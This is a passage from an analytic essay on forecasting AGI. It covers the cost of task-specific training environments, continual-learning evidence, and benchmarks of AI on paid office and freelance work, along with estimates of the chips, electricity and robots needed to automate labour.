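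At these prices, training for one kind of office work would cost roughly $50,000, with $20,000 for a copy of the software and, for each of ten tasks, $600 for the task itself and $2,400 for computing. Ten tasks may well be too few to teach a dependable skill. With 200 tasks, the cost is $620,000.

Even at the higher figure, training for every computer task would cost little compared with the national wage bill. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* counted 10,131 tasks that Americans do on computers. Training a model for each at $620,000 would cost about $6.3 billion. According to Mechanize, workers in the United States earn around $18 trillion a year, so this comes to about 35 cents per $1,000 of one year's wages. The estimate assumes that someone can write a grader for every task and, more doubtfully, that training for a task in one firm is enough for every other firm.

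### When the training pays for itself

The amount of work needed to recover the cost is easy to calculate:

hours to break even = cost of training ÷ saving per hour

If training costs $50,000 and the system saves $20 for each hour of work it takes over, the developer recovers the money after the system has taken over 2,500 hours of work. How long that takes depends on how common the task is.

| Cost of training | Hours to break even | One firm with 200 hours a year | Many firms with 500,000 hours a year in total |
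|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100 | 6 months | Less than a day |
| $50,000 | 2,500 | 12.5 years | About 2 days |
| $620,000 | 31,000 | 155 years | About 3 weeks |

Half a million hours a year is only about 250 full-time jobs, so a task doesn't have to be very common for the training to pay for itself. But customers will want to keep some of the saving, and if they keep half, the developer needs twice as many hours.

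The single firm's software or customers will probably change within 12.5 years. If it had to spend another $50,000 every three years, it would need at least 833 hours of the work a year to break even. Teaching a new employee the task might take two days each from the employee and a colleague, or $1,280 at $40 an hour.

Whether a task can be trained at "reasonable cost" therefore varies across the economy. The trainable reading is plausible for work that many firms do in much the same way, but at these prices it is false for work specific to one firm. Much cheaper training would change this, as the first row shows, if the cheaper environments still taught the skill properly.

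### Whether training skills one by one shows that generality is missing

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that the market for training environments is evidence against AGI being close. AI companies pay suppliers to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel reasons that this spending only makes sense if models won't soon learn on the job, in which case AGI isn't imminent.

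Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist who had been deciding whether each dot on a set of slides was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said they could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides isn't worth the money, and the next small task would need another. He says people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and context, and that these differ from one person and one day to the next.

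The choice between pointless spending and distant AGI leaves out the possibility that a model could learn on the job, but so slowly or expensively that teaching it common software in advance would still make sense. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools. His argument is much stronger for work peculiar to one laboratory, because the break-even time for that work is many years.

Karpathy thinks language models don't learn on the job because they have nothing like sleep. He suspects that people turn some of the day's experience into lasting knowledge overnight, whereas a model starts each new session from the same state. He had just written a small chatbot program with his own method of coordinating eight processors, and the coding models kept trying to restore the standard method. But those were the models of October 2025, and by February 2026 Amodei was saying that some Anthropic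 engineers no longer wrote any code.

Amodei told Patel that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. He compared them with the text used to train early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of writing, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects the same to happen as training spreads from mathematics contests to programming and then to other work.

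Reed objects that Amodei answered Patel's repeated challenges with only this analogy, and that an AI company with good evidence would have shown it by now. The analogy is also weak in practice because the internet supplied GPT-2's broad range of text almost for free, whereas people have to build the environments.

A different reply is that a model doesn't need to change its weights to learn a job, because it can read what it needs. Amodei said that a model can read a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks. A new programmer might need six months to get to know a company's code, while the model reads it.

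Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of it is written down. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience, and he has found no comparable way to help a language model improve at picking clips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks developers could imitate continual learning much better than they do and have put remarkably little effort into it. He thinks the important difference between people and models is how much they learn from each example.

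People also train for particular jobs. An airline pilot who moves to a different type of aircraft has to practise in a simulator and pass a test, which is much like a training environment with a grader. Nobody concludes from this that pilots lack general intelligence, so training for a task can't by itself disqualify a system. But the pilot doesn't need hundreds of scored attempts at every manoeuvre, and can learn a new employer's paperwork by asking a colleague. The amount of training a system needs therefore matters, and a definition can set a numerical limit on it.

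### Evidence that training transfers

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI agents in one environment and tested them in others, some of which required different background knowledge and different kinds of action. The training usually helped in the unfamiliar environments, but the agents did significantly better in the one where they had practised. Sometimes the training made them worse in a new environment, and the size of the effect depended heavily on which environment it was.

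This is weak evidence against Amodei's view, because he expects generalisation to come from training on a broad range of tasks, and these agents were trained in a single environment. At least some of the experiments also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model far smaller than those the leading companies sell.

How well training transfers also depends on the design of the environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training transfers better when the agent sees richer information and has to do more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent saw consistently improved its results in other fields. For the invoice task, this suggests that an agent might learn more from a copy of the accounting software cluttered with old messages than from a clean one.

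GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence for generalisation in a leading model, but those games are far simpler than a job. A more informative test would be to train a model on 30 occupations and measure how much it improved on those and on ten others. If it improved nearly as much on the ten as on the 30, Patel's argument from the market for environments would be much weaker.

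### Evidence of learning after release

Continual learning means improving through experience without losing what one already knows. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, though he thought AI could earn trillions of dollars without it.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one test, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels and unexplained conventions, such as listing some prices in dollars and others in cents. A system that works out these conventions early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

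The researchers ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question. The difference measures learning, as opposed to ability that the system already had:

share of possible gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have achieved 25% of the possible gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the best actual result, 25.4%, when given the full record of its earlier work. Software designed to manage memories did worse. One such system, ACE, cost the most to run and achieved only 8.6%.

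These results partly support both sides. Keeping everything in view, a simple substitute for learning, works better than Patel's account might suggest. But the best system still missed three quarters of the possible improvement, and a common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback. A person might not reach the maximum score either, so the missing three quarters does not measure the gap between the system and a human employee.

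A later test resembles office work more closely. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task consists of five assignments that build on one another. The system can keep notes, but its weights stay fixed. With one chance to revise failed work after feedback, the best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

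Those figures combine failure to learn with failure to do the work. A system has to pass each assignment to reach the next, so one that fails the first also misses the other four. Feedback and a second attempt produced a median gain of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems tested, less than an employer would hope for after explaining to an employee what was wrong.

Other researchers agree that AI agents do not yet improve reliably. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat the same errors and handle outdated information poorly. But AI systems may be able to share what they do learn more easily than people can. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that experience stored by one model remained useful to another, so a firm could pass on what one agent had learned to all its agents.

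### Wording that limits the training

A contract or forecast that wants the ready-now reading could say:

> "One system must do all the tasks. The developer must fix its weights before the tester chooses the tasks. For each occupation, the system may use the documents that a new employee would receive and up to 40 hours of instruction from one person. For at least a quarter of the occupations tested, the developer must not have built a training environment."

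The 40 hours allow for learning on the job, which people also need, and would fit Nilsson's idea of a system that people can teach. The last sentence prevents a developer from passing by training the system on every listed occupation beforehand. Enforcing it requires an auditor with access to the developer's training records, which many companies would resist.

For the trainable reading, the wording needs limits on money, time and data:

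> "For each occupation, the developer may spend up to $50,000 and 30 days on additional training, using only data that an ordinary employer in that occupation already holds. The limit includes environments, graders, computing and experts' time since 1 January 2025. Occupations that share an environment divide its cost equally."

Without a starting date, a developer could spend millions on training for an occupation the week before the test and count none of it toward the limit. A fixed limit of $50,000 is also generous for rare work. The parties could instead limit spending to what one ordinary employer would save in two years. For work that takes 200 hours a year at $20 an hour, that would be $8,000. This limit is better for a forecast about jobs because it tests whether the employer would have a reason to pay for the training.

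Parties who accept a pool of systems can add that "the developer may use any number of systems, provided that software chooses between them". If they want a single system, they should require the same version to pass every test, because training for one occupation can damage performance in another.

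## Testing AI systems on paid work

Since 2025, several groups have tried to test whether AI systems can do most paid work by giving them samples of office and freelance work. The results differ enormously between tests. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on one test but 6% of projects on another, so either figure alone would be misleading.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers the 44 mostly digital occupations described earlier, with 30 tasks for each. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work an expert produced in response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, by Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI, summarises one task in which the system has to prepare a quotation for a medical equipment customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and some international standards that it has to look up. The experts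 had an average of 14 years' experience, and people reviewed every task at least three times.

Patwardhan and colleagues say a task takes an expert seven hours on average, though the mean for the full set in their summary statistics is 8.6 hours. A few very long tasks raise the average. Half the tasks take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

Models are graded on a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first round of tests, each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok's output occasionally mentioned Grok by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

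The usual score is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (comparisons the AI won + ties) ÷ all comparisons

A model as good as the expert would score well below 100% on this scale. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Two equally good workers who tied 14% of the time would each win 43%, for a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Two experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when just one of them called it a tie.

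The best model in the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, that rate had reached 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gave ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the firm Artificial Analysis. An AI judge in that version compares models only with one another, as Brand and Burnham described it in February, so the ratings don't measure how often a model matches a human. OpenAI published no GDPval score with GPT-6 Astra in September.

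### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mainly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. They bought old projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer needed and the finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing off their features.

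Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's. The AI passes if a majority judge that its product satisfies the brief at least as well and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement after finding that work could satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

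The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. A better reason to trust the low scores is that many failures were obvious. About 18% of the products had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes.

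In October 2025 the best system, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026) dates the next big jump to July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some early reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5.

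Part of this rise may have come from giving the models more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that models in the first tests had one hour and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. Claude Opus 4.5 already had the extra time and software and scored only about 4%, so those alone didn't raise scores much. The critic may have helped more, but measuring its effect would require running the older models with it.

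The 15.8% is a share of projects, and the share of their total value may be different. Manus produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in 2025, but those projects were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted product would have cost about $950, more than the $633 freelancers charged on average. The real cost was lower because many runs stopped before the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one product in six that was good enough.

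### Office work with messy files

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the system only the files it needs, whereas office workers usually have to find them. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that includes the search. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, hired bankers, consultants and lawyers to act out 33 client projects. They took roles such as partner and analyst, worked for five to ten days, and left behind an average of 166 files per project, along with emails and calendars. The test's 480 tasks use this material. In one, the system must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from a separate set of accounts.

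Experts listed the requirements for each answer, about four on average, and a system passes only if its answer meets all of them. An AI model checks this, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 sample judgements. That rate is plausible because the requirements are mostly specific facts.

The best system in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks on an average attempt. Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times, and the repeats are more informative than the average:

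| Result over eight attempts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed every time | 13.4% |
| Passed at least once but not every time | 23.3% |
| Never passed | 63.3% |

The system passed a small group of tasks reliably but had almost no chance of passing most of the others. If every task had been equally hard, with a 24% chance of success, it would almost never have passed one eight times in a row. An employer who could identify the reliable group in advance could give the system those tasks with little checking.

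By February the best score had risen to 30%, set by Claude Opus 4.6. Brand and Burnham suspect that the test underrates models because it makes them work with 79 unfamiliar tools when they would do better writing ordinary code. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) later ran the test with its own harness and default reasoning settings, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

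### AI managers in a real café and shop

All of these tests end when the system submits its work, but someone running a business has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) describes a real café and a shop in which AI managers have to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. He says these experiments, though odd, are among the best attempts so far to measure how much worse AI does at messy work than at clean tests. He considers the nature of that gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

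A trial like this includes much of what the benchmarks leave out. Nobody writes the manager a brief, and a careless order in March may leave the café short of cash in April. The trial also measures profit, which everyone understands.

But profit can be a misleading measure of how good the manager is, because it also depends on what the manager costs. Suppose a café earns $7,000 a month before management costs with a human manager who is paid $5,000, and $4,000 with an AI manager that costs $500 to run. The AI is a much worse manager, but the owner keeps $3,500 with it and only $2,000 with the human.

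One café is also a tiny sample, and its takings depend on the street and the weather as well as on its manager. A fair trial would need several similar cafés, some with human managers. The organisers would have to record every hour they spent correcting the AI's mistakes and charge that time to the café it managed. Even then, the trial would test only management, since people would still be making the coffee.

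### Why scores differ so much

In February 2026, the same generation of models produced top scores of 74%, 30% and 4% on the three benchmarks.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones as well | Only what the task needs |
| Usual product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Short written answers | Designs, videos, 3D models |
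| Standard | As good as an expert's work | Every requirement met | As good as a freelancer's work and acceptable to a client |
| Who grades | Experts | An AI model | Trained evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't be the main reason scores differ between the benchmarks, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and only the middle score. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. By contrast, length predicts difficulty fairly well for the software tasks behind METR's time horizons.

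The type of product seems to matter more. Most Remote Labor Index projects produce visual or audio work, and Mazeika and colleagues found that systems often couldn't inspect and correct such work. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

Full instructions also raise scores. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. An employee could ask what the manager meant, but none of the three benchmarks allows this.

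Giving partial credit can raise a score substantially. Gemini 3 Flash's score on APEX-Agents rises from 24.0% to 39.5% if it gets credit for each requirement it met. The gap was wider on AutomationBench, a test of office software use. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the share of objectives that a model achieved without breaking a rule, and gave GPT-5.5 42.1%. OpenAI's table lists 12.9% for the same model on the ordinary version of the test. The two versions use different sets of tasks, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference.

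AI judges can badly overrate new models. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of projects. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two products, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold set in a contract.

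The newest models show the same spread. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 fields, GPT-6 Astra fully passed 42.6% and scored 73.1% with partial credit. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test of 50 tax assignments, where the system must search client records for problems the client may have missed, Astra passed 4.8% of attempts. The best model on that test, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%.

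### From a score to a claim about work

Getting from a test score to a claim about the economy takes four steps, and the claim can go wrong at any of them.

1. From the attempts to the tasks. A score describes what a model did with certain tools on certain days. It will be too high if the developer trained the model on the same tasks, which is easier when they are public, as all 480 in APEX-Agents are. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. A score can also be too low because the tools were poor.
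2. From the sampled tasks to all tasks. The 220 graded GDPval tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%. A random 14% would be a perfectly good sample, but this one isn't random. Models may be worse at exactly the work it leaves out, such as anything that needs personal data or a company's own software.
3. From tasks to occupations. Mercor asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time, and the core work of the profession took only 47% of it. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Some of those meetings would disappear if a machine did the core work, but somebody would still have to see the clients.
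4. From occupations to the economy. On the figures given earlier, GDPval's 44 occupations account for about a sixth of all American pay. A perfect score would reveal little about the other five sixths, which include nearly all physical work.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and many of its projects are in design and animation, which employ a small part of the workforce. A system could therefore fail every project and still be able to do most of the world's paid work. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is strong evidence that it doesn't meet the LEAP panel's definition, which requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is much weaker evidence that Fable 5 doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" work.

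### What a 75% win-or-tie rate means for a job

Suppose a model has a 75% win-or-tie rate on GDPval's accounting tasks. A headline might say that AI can now do 75% of an accountant's job, which would be 30 hours of a 40-hour week.

GDPval leaves out much of the accountant's week. Suppose the accountant spends 16 hours on self-contained tasks like those in the test, and the other 24 on telephone calls, finding out what clients want and chasing missing receipts. Even if every win or tie saved all the time a task takes, a model that won or tied on 75% of the tasks would take on only 12 of those 16 hours.

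Somebody also has to check the work, since nobody knows beforehand which quarter of it will be worse than the accountant's own. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a task took an expert 404 minutes on average and that reviewing a model's version took 109. If the accountant reviews everything and redoes whatever falls short, the average time per task is:

checking + failure rate × doing it by hand = 109 + 0.25 × 404 = 210 minutes

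This ignores the few minutes that the model takes. The saving is 194 minutes out of 404, or 48%.

| | Hours a week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's whole job | 40 | 100% |
| Work that resembles the test | 16 | 40% |
| Part of it where the model equals or beats the expert | 12 | 30% |
| Time saved after checking and redoing | 7.7 | 19% |

The same calculation gives a simple rule:

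share of time saved ≈ success rate − (checking time ÷ time to do it by hand)

With these times, trying a model first saves time only if its success rate is above 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues counted only outright wins as successes. They estimated that trying GPT-4o first would have made experts take about 15% longer than working alone, and that trying GPT-5 first would have made them 1.12 times as fast.

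The estimated saving of 7.7 hours could easily be too low. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to make a careful comparison, and an accountant who knew the client might need only 30, which would raise the saving to nearly 11 hours. Work that lost a comparison may also be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated it acceptable but weaker about half the time and preferred it to the human's work 23% of the time.

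But in about 3% of those ratings, the raters judged the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If the same proportion applied to our accounting model, which loses a quarter of its comparisons, about one piece of work in 130 would be catastrophic. An accountant with thousands of clients would have to check everything, and a tired reviewer may still miss a catastrophic error.

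Saving 19% of the hours also does not automate 19% of the jobs. An accounting firm might employ fewer people, or it might keep all its staff and take on more clients because accounts now cost less to prepare.

### Why the tests are still worth running

Patwardhan and colleagues make the best case for measuring capability directly. Figures on adoption and growth lag behind capability because new technologies, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through the economy. A test can show what a model could do before any firm buys it, which gives governments and workers some time to prepare.

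Researchers can also repeat a test by giving next year's model the same 240 freelance projects and judging it by the same standard, whereas nobody can rerun last year's labour market without AI to see what difference it made. Disputes about test results are also much easier to settle than disputes about why a firm stopped hiring, because people can open the files and see, for example, that a 3D model of a bathroom has no proper walls.

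Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful as their scores rise, though more as assistants than as replacements for whole jobs. They think that if models reached the top of all three benchmarks, people in these professions would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. This seems the right way to interpret high scores on self-contained tasks. For a contract that depends on whether AGI has been achieved, the Remote Labor Index is the best template of the three, because its tasks are mostly private, its graders are human and its standard is whether a client would accept the work. The parties would need to add the occupations it leaves out and allow the system to talk to the client.

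### Checklist for a new result

1. Find out what counted as a success, and use the share of whole tasks passed if the headline figure includes partial credit.
2. Ask how a second professional would have scored under the same rule. On GDPval the answer is somewhere above 50%, depending on ties.
3. See who graded the work. If it was an AI model, look for a check against human graders that used models as new as the one on test.
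4. Compare two models only if they had the same harness, time limit and budget.
5. Check whether the tasks were public before the developer trained the model.
6. List the kinds of work the test excludes, and estimate how many hours people in the occupation spend on them.
7. Look for results from repeated attempts, and for the worst failure as well as the average.
8. Work out the cost of each accepted result, including failed attempts, checking and repairs.
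9. Write down the exact claim the result is supposed to support, and mark which of the four steps from attempts to the economy rest on evidence.

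## Counting the machines, chips and power the work needs

A system can do a task well without having the capacity to do much of it. Suppose 100,000 people check mortgage applications for a living, and a company shows that its AI checks them just as well. If the company has only enough chips to replace 5,000 of those people, it can do only 5% of the work.

All the mortgage work counts towards AGI if "can do the task" means a successful demonstration, but only a twentieth of it, or none, counts if the phrase means enough capacity to do the task wherever people now do it. The survey definition of HLMI covers only feasibility, which suggests that a demonstration is enough. The LEAP panel's "commercially available system" has to be on sale, but the definition doesn't specify how much of it customers must be able to buy. OpenAI's charter is compatible with either reading.

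A cost limit partly accounts for limited capacity, because a shortage of chips raises the price of using them. But a tester who buys one hour of work pays today's price, not the price if every bank ordered at once. Capacity also differs from deployment, since a company could own enough chips to do all the mortgage work while banks kept employing people to do it.

### Computing for office work

For work done on a computer, capacity is a simple division:

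workers matched = computing available per day ÷ computing needed for one person's day of work

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) used OpenAI's chips and the number of ChatGPT messages to estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It was harder to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work.

| Basis for a day of human work | Tokens needed | Workers matched |
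|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

METR's tasks seem the better guide because they show what a model used to finish real work, though all of that work was in software. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, which gave only about 100,000 workers.

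These figures cover only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and running 7 million copies of a model instead of one would not help with a task it always fails.

### A computing cost for each kind of work

The computing needed for an hour of work varies from one kind of work to another. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, an economic model of a world with AGI, gives each kind of work ω its own computing cost, α(ω). This is the amount of computing that replaces one person at that work. The total amount of each kind of work done is:

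X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) ÷ α(ω)

For each kind of work ω, L(ω) is the number of people doing it and Q(ω) is the computing assigned to it. If α is 20, then 20 units of computing do the work of one person. If α is infinite, no amount of computing can do that work. In the model, AGI exists once α is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo compares AGI to a recipe for turning computing into work, and stresses that having the recipe doesn't make it practical to automate everything.

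Suppose an office employs 300 people, any of whom can translate, keep accounts or negotiate contracts, and 100 of them do each.

| Work | α | Computing needed to replace 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 | 100 |
| Accounts | 10 | 1,000 |
| Negotiation | 100 | 10,000 |

With 1,100 units of computing, the office could automate all its translation and accounts but none of its negotiation. AI can do every task on the list, so AGI exists by Restrepo's definition, but the office has enough computing for only two thirds of the work. Covering the rest would take about ten times as many chips. If α for negotiation were infinite, the office would look the same from outside, with 100 people still negotiating, but buying more chips would never help. Someone has to test the system on a negotiation to tell the two cases apart.

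In a July 2025 draft of the same chapter, Restrepo worked out how the transition to AGI depends on the supply of chips. If chips are scarce, then among the kinds of work done by people with the same skills, machines first take over those that need the least computing. Wages adjust gradually, which gives workers some warning. If chips are plentiful, machines take over each kind of work as soon as AI can do it, and the wages of the people who did it can fall suddenly.

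When different people do different jobs, their pay also affects which jobs are worth automating. If a unit of computing costs $2 an hour and α is 30, the machine costs $60 an hour. It would be worth using to replace a lawyer on $100 an hour but not a clerk on $25. Scarce chips could therefore go to legal work first, even if clerical work needed less computing.

### Chips, memory and electricity in 2026

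Data centres held about 20 million AI chips in August 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. The number is doubling roughly every nine months and is on course to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

Counting chips probably understates the growth in capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times over the same period. One likely reason is that, on long tasks, how fast memory feeds data to the chip often limits a model more than how fast the chip does arithmetic, so a chip with faster memory can run more agents.

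The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, also limits how many chips companies can make. Li and Bye (2026) therefore based their forecast in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* on shipments of this memory. They estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now, although slow data centre construction may delay them.

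If that is right, there may be enough chips for AI to do American office work within a few years of a demonstration that it can. The wait could be longer worldwide, and AI companies also need chips for other purposes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only about 44% of OpenAI's computing went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments.

Electricity use is harder to estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, needed over 10 gigawatts in January, about twice what New York City uses. That is around 670 watts per unit. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, which at that rate would draw about 320 megawatts. Divided among 7 million digital workers, that is 46 watts each, or 1.1 kilowatt-hours per 24-hour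 day. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each worker would cost 11 cents a day.

The power needed depends on where the true figure falls in Epoch AI's wide range. If the same chips matched only 400,000 people, each digital worker would need 800 watts, and 100 million of them would need 80 gigawatts, eight times what all AI chips needed in January. Even then, the electricity would be cheap compared with wages. The difficulty would be building power stations and connecting them in time.

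### Building robots for physical work

Restrepo's model covers physical work by letting Q stand for energy and computing together. It assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the work requires, but someone still has to build that machinery.

A general-purpose robot needs actuators (the motors that move its joints), hands, batteries, sensors and a computer. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares these parts to those of a car and expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars if factories made as many humanoids as cars. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus.

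Hands are the most disputed part. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, journalist Timothy B. Lee and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra debate whether robots are of little use today because of their bodies or their software. Lee points out that a human hand is full of touch sensors, and that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem.

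Binder offers some support for Cotra's view. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. These examples are good evidence that a clumsy hand can do skilled work under intelligent control. They are weaker evidence about cost, because remote control was worth paying for only where a person couldn't be present.

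Whether a robot is worth buying can depend on its battery life and how often it needs repairs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, if it lasted that long. If it lasted a year, its purchase price would work out to about $3.40 per hour of work, but if a worn-out motor ruined it after a week, the figure would be $179. Lee describes a prototype that might run for only an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He also once wrote that Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels, seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger but the robots were still not everywhere, which he attributes partly to maintenance and thin profit margins.

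Cotra believes manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Suppose they made 100,000 useful ones in the first year and doubled output every year after that.

| Year | Robots built that year | Total built so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 3.1 million |
| 7 | 6.4 million | 12.7 million |
| 9 | 25.6 million | 51.1 million |

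Building 50 million robots would take about nine years. If each worked 80 hours a week, together they would work as many hours as 100 million full-time employees. Starting from 10,000 a year instead would delay reaching 50 million until the thirteenth year, and doubling output only every two years would delay it until the sixteenth. A short lifespan would not reduce the number in service much, because most of the robots would be new. If each lasted three years, about 45 million would still be working at the end of year nine.

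### Whether AGI would shorten the wait

Binder thinks the wait would be short, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate robots, and those robots can build more robots. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots staffed the factories, far more output could go into building new ones. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction. *The industrial explosion* also estimates that fully automated factories and machinery could copy themselves about once a year.

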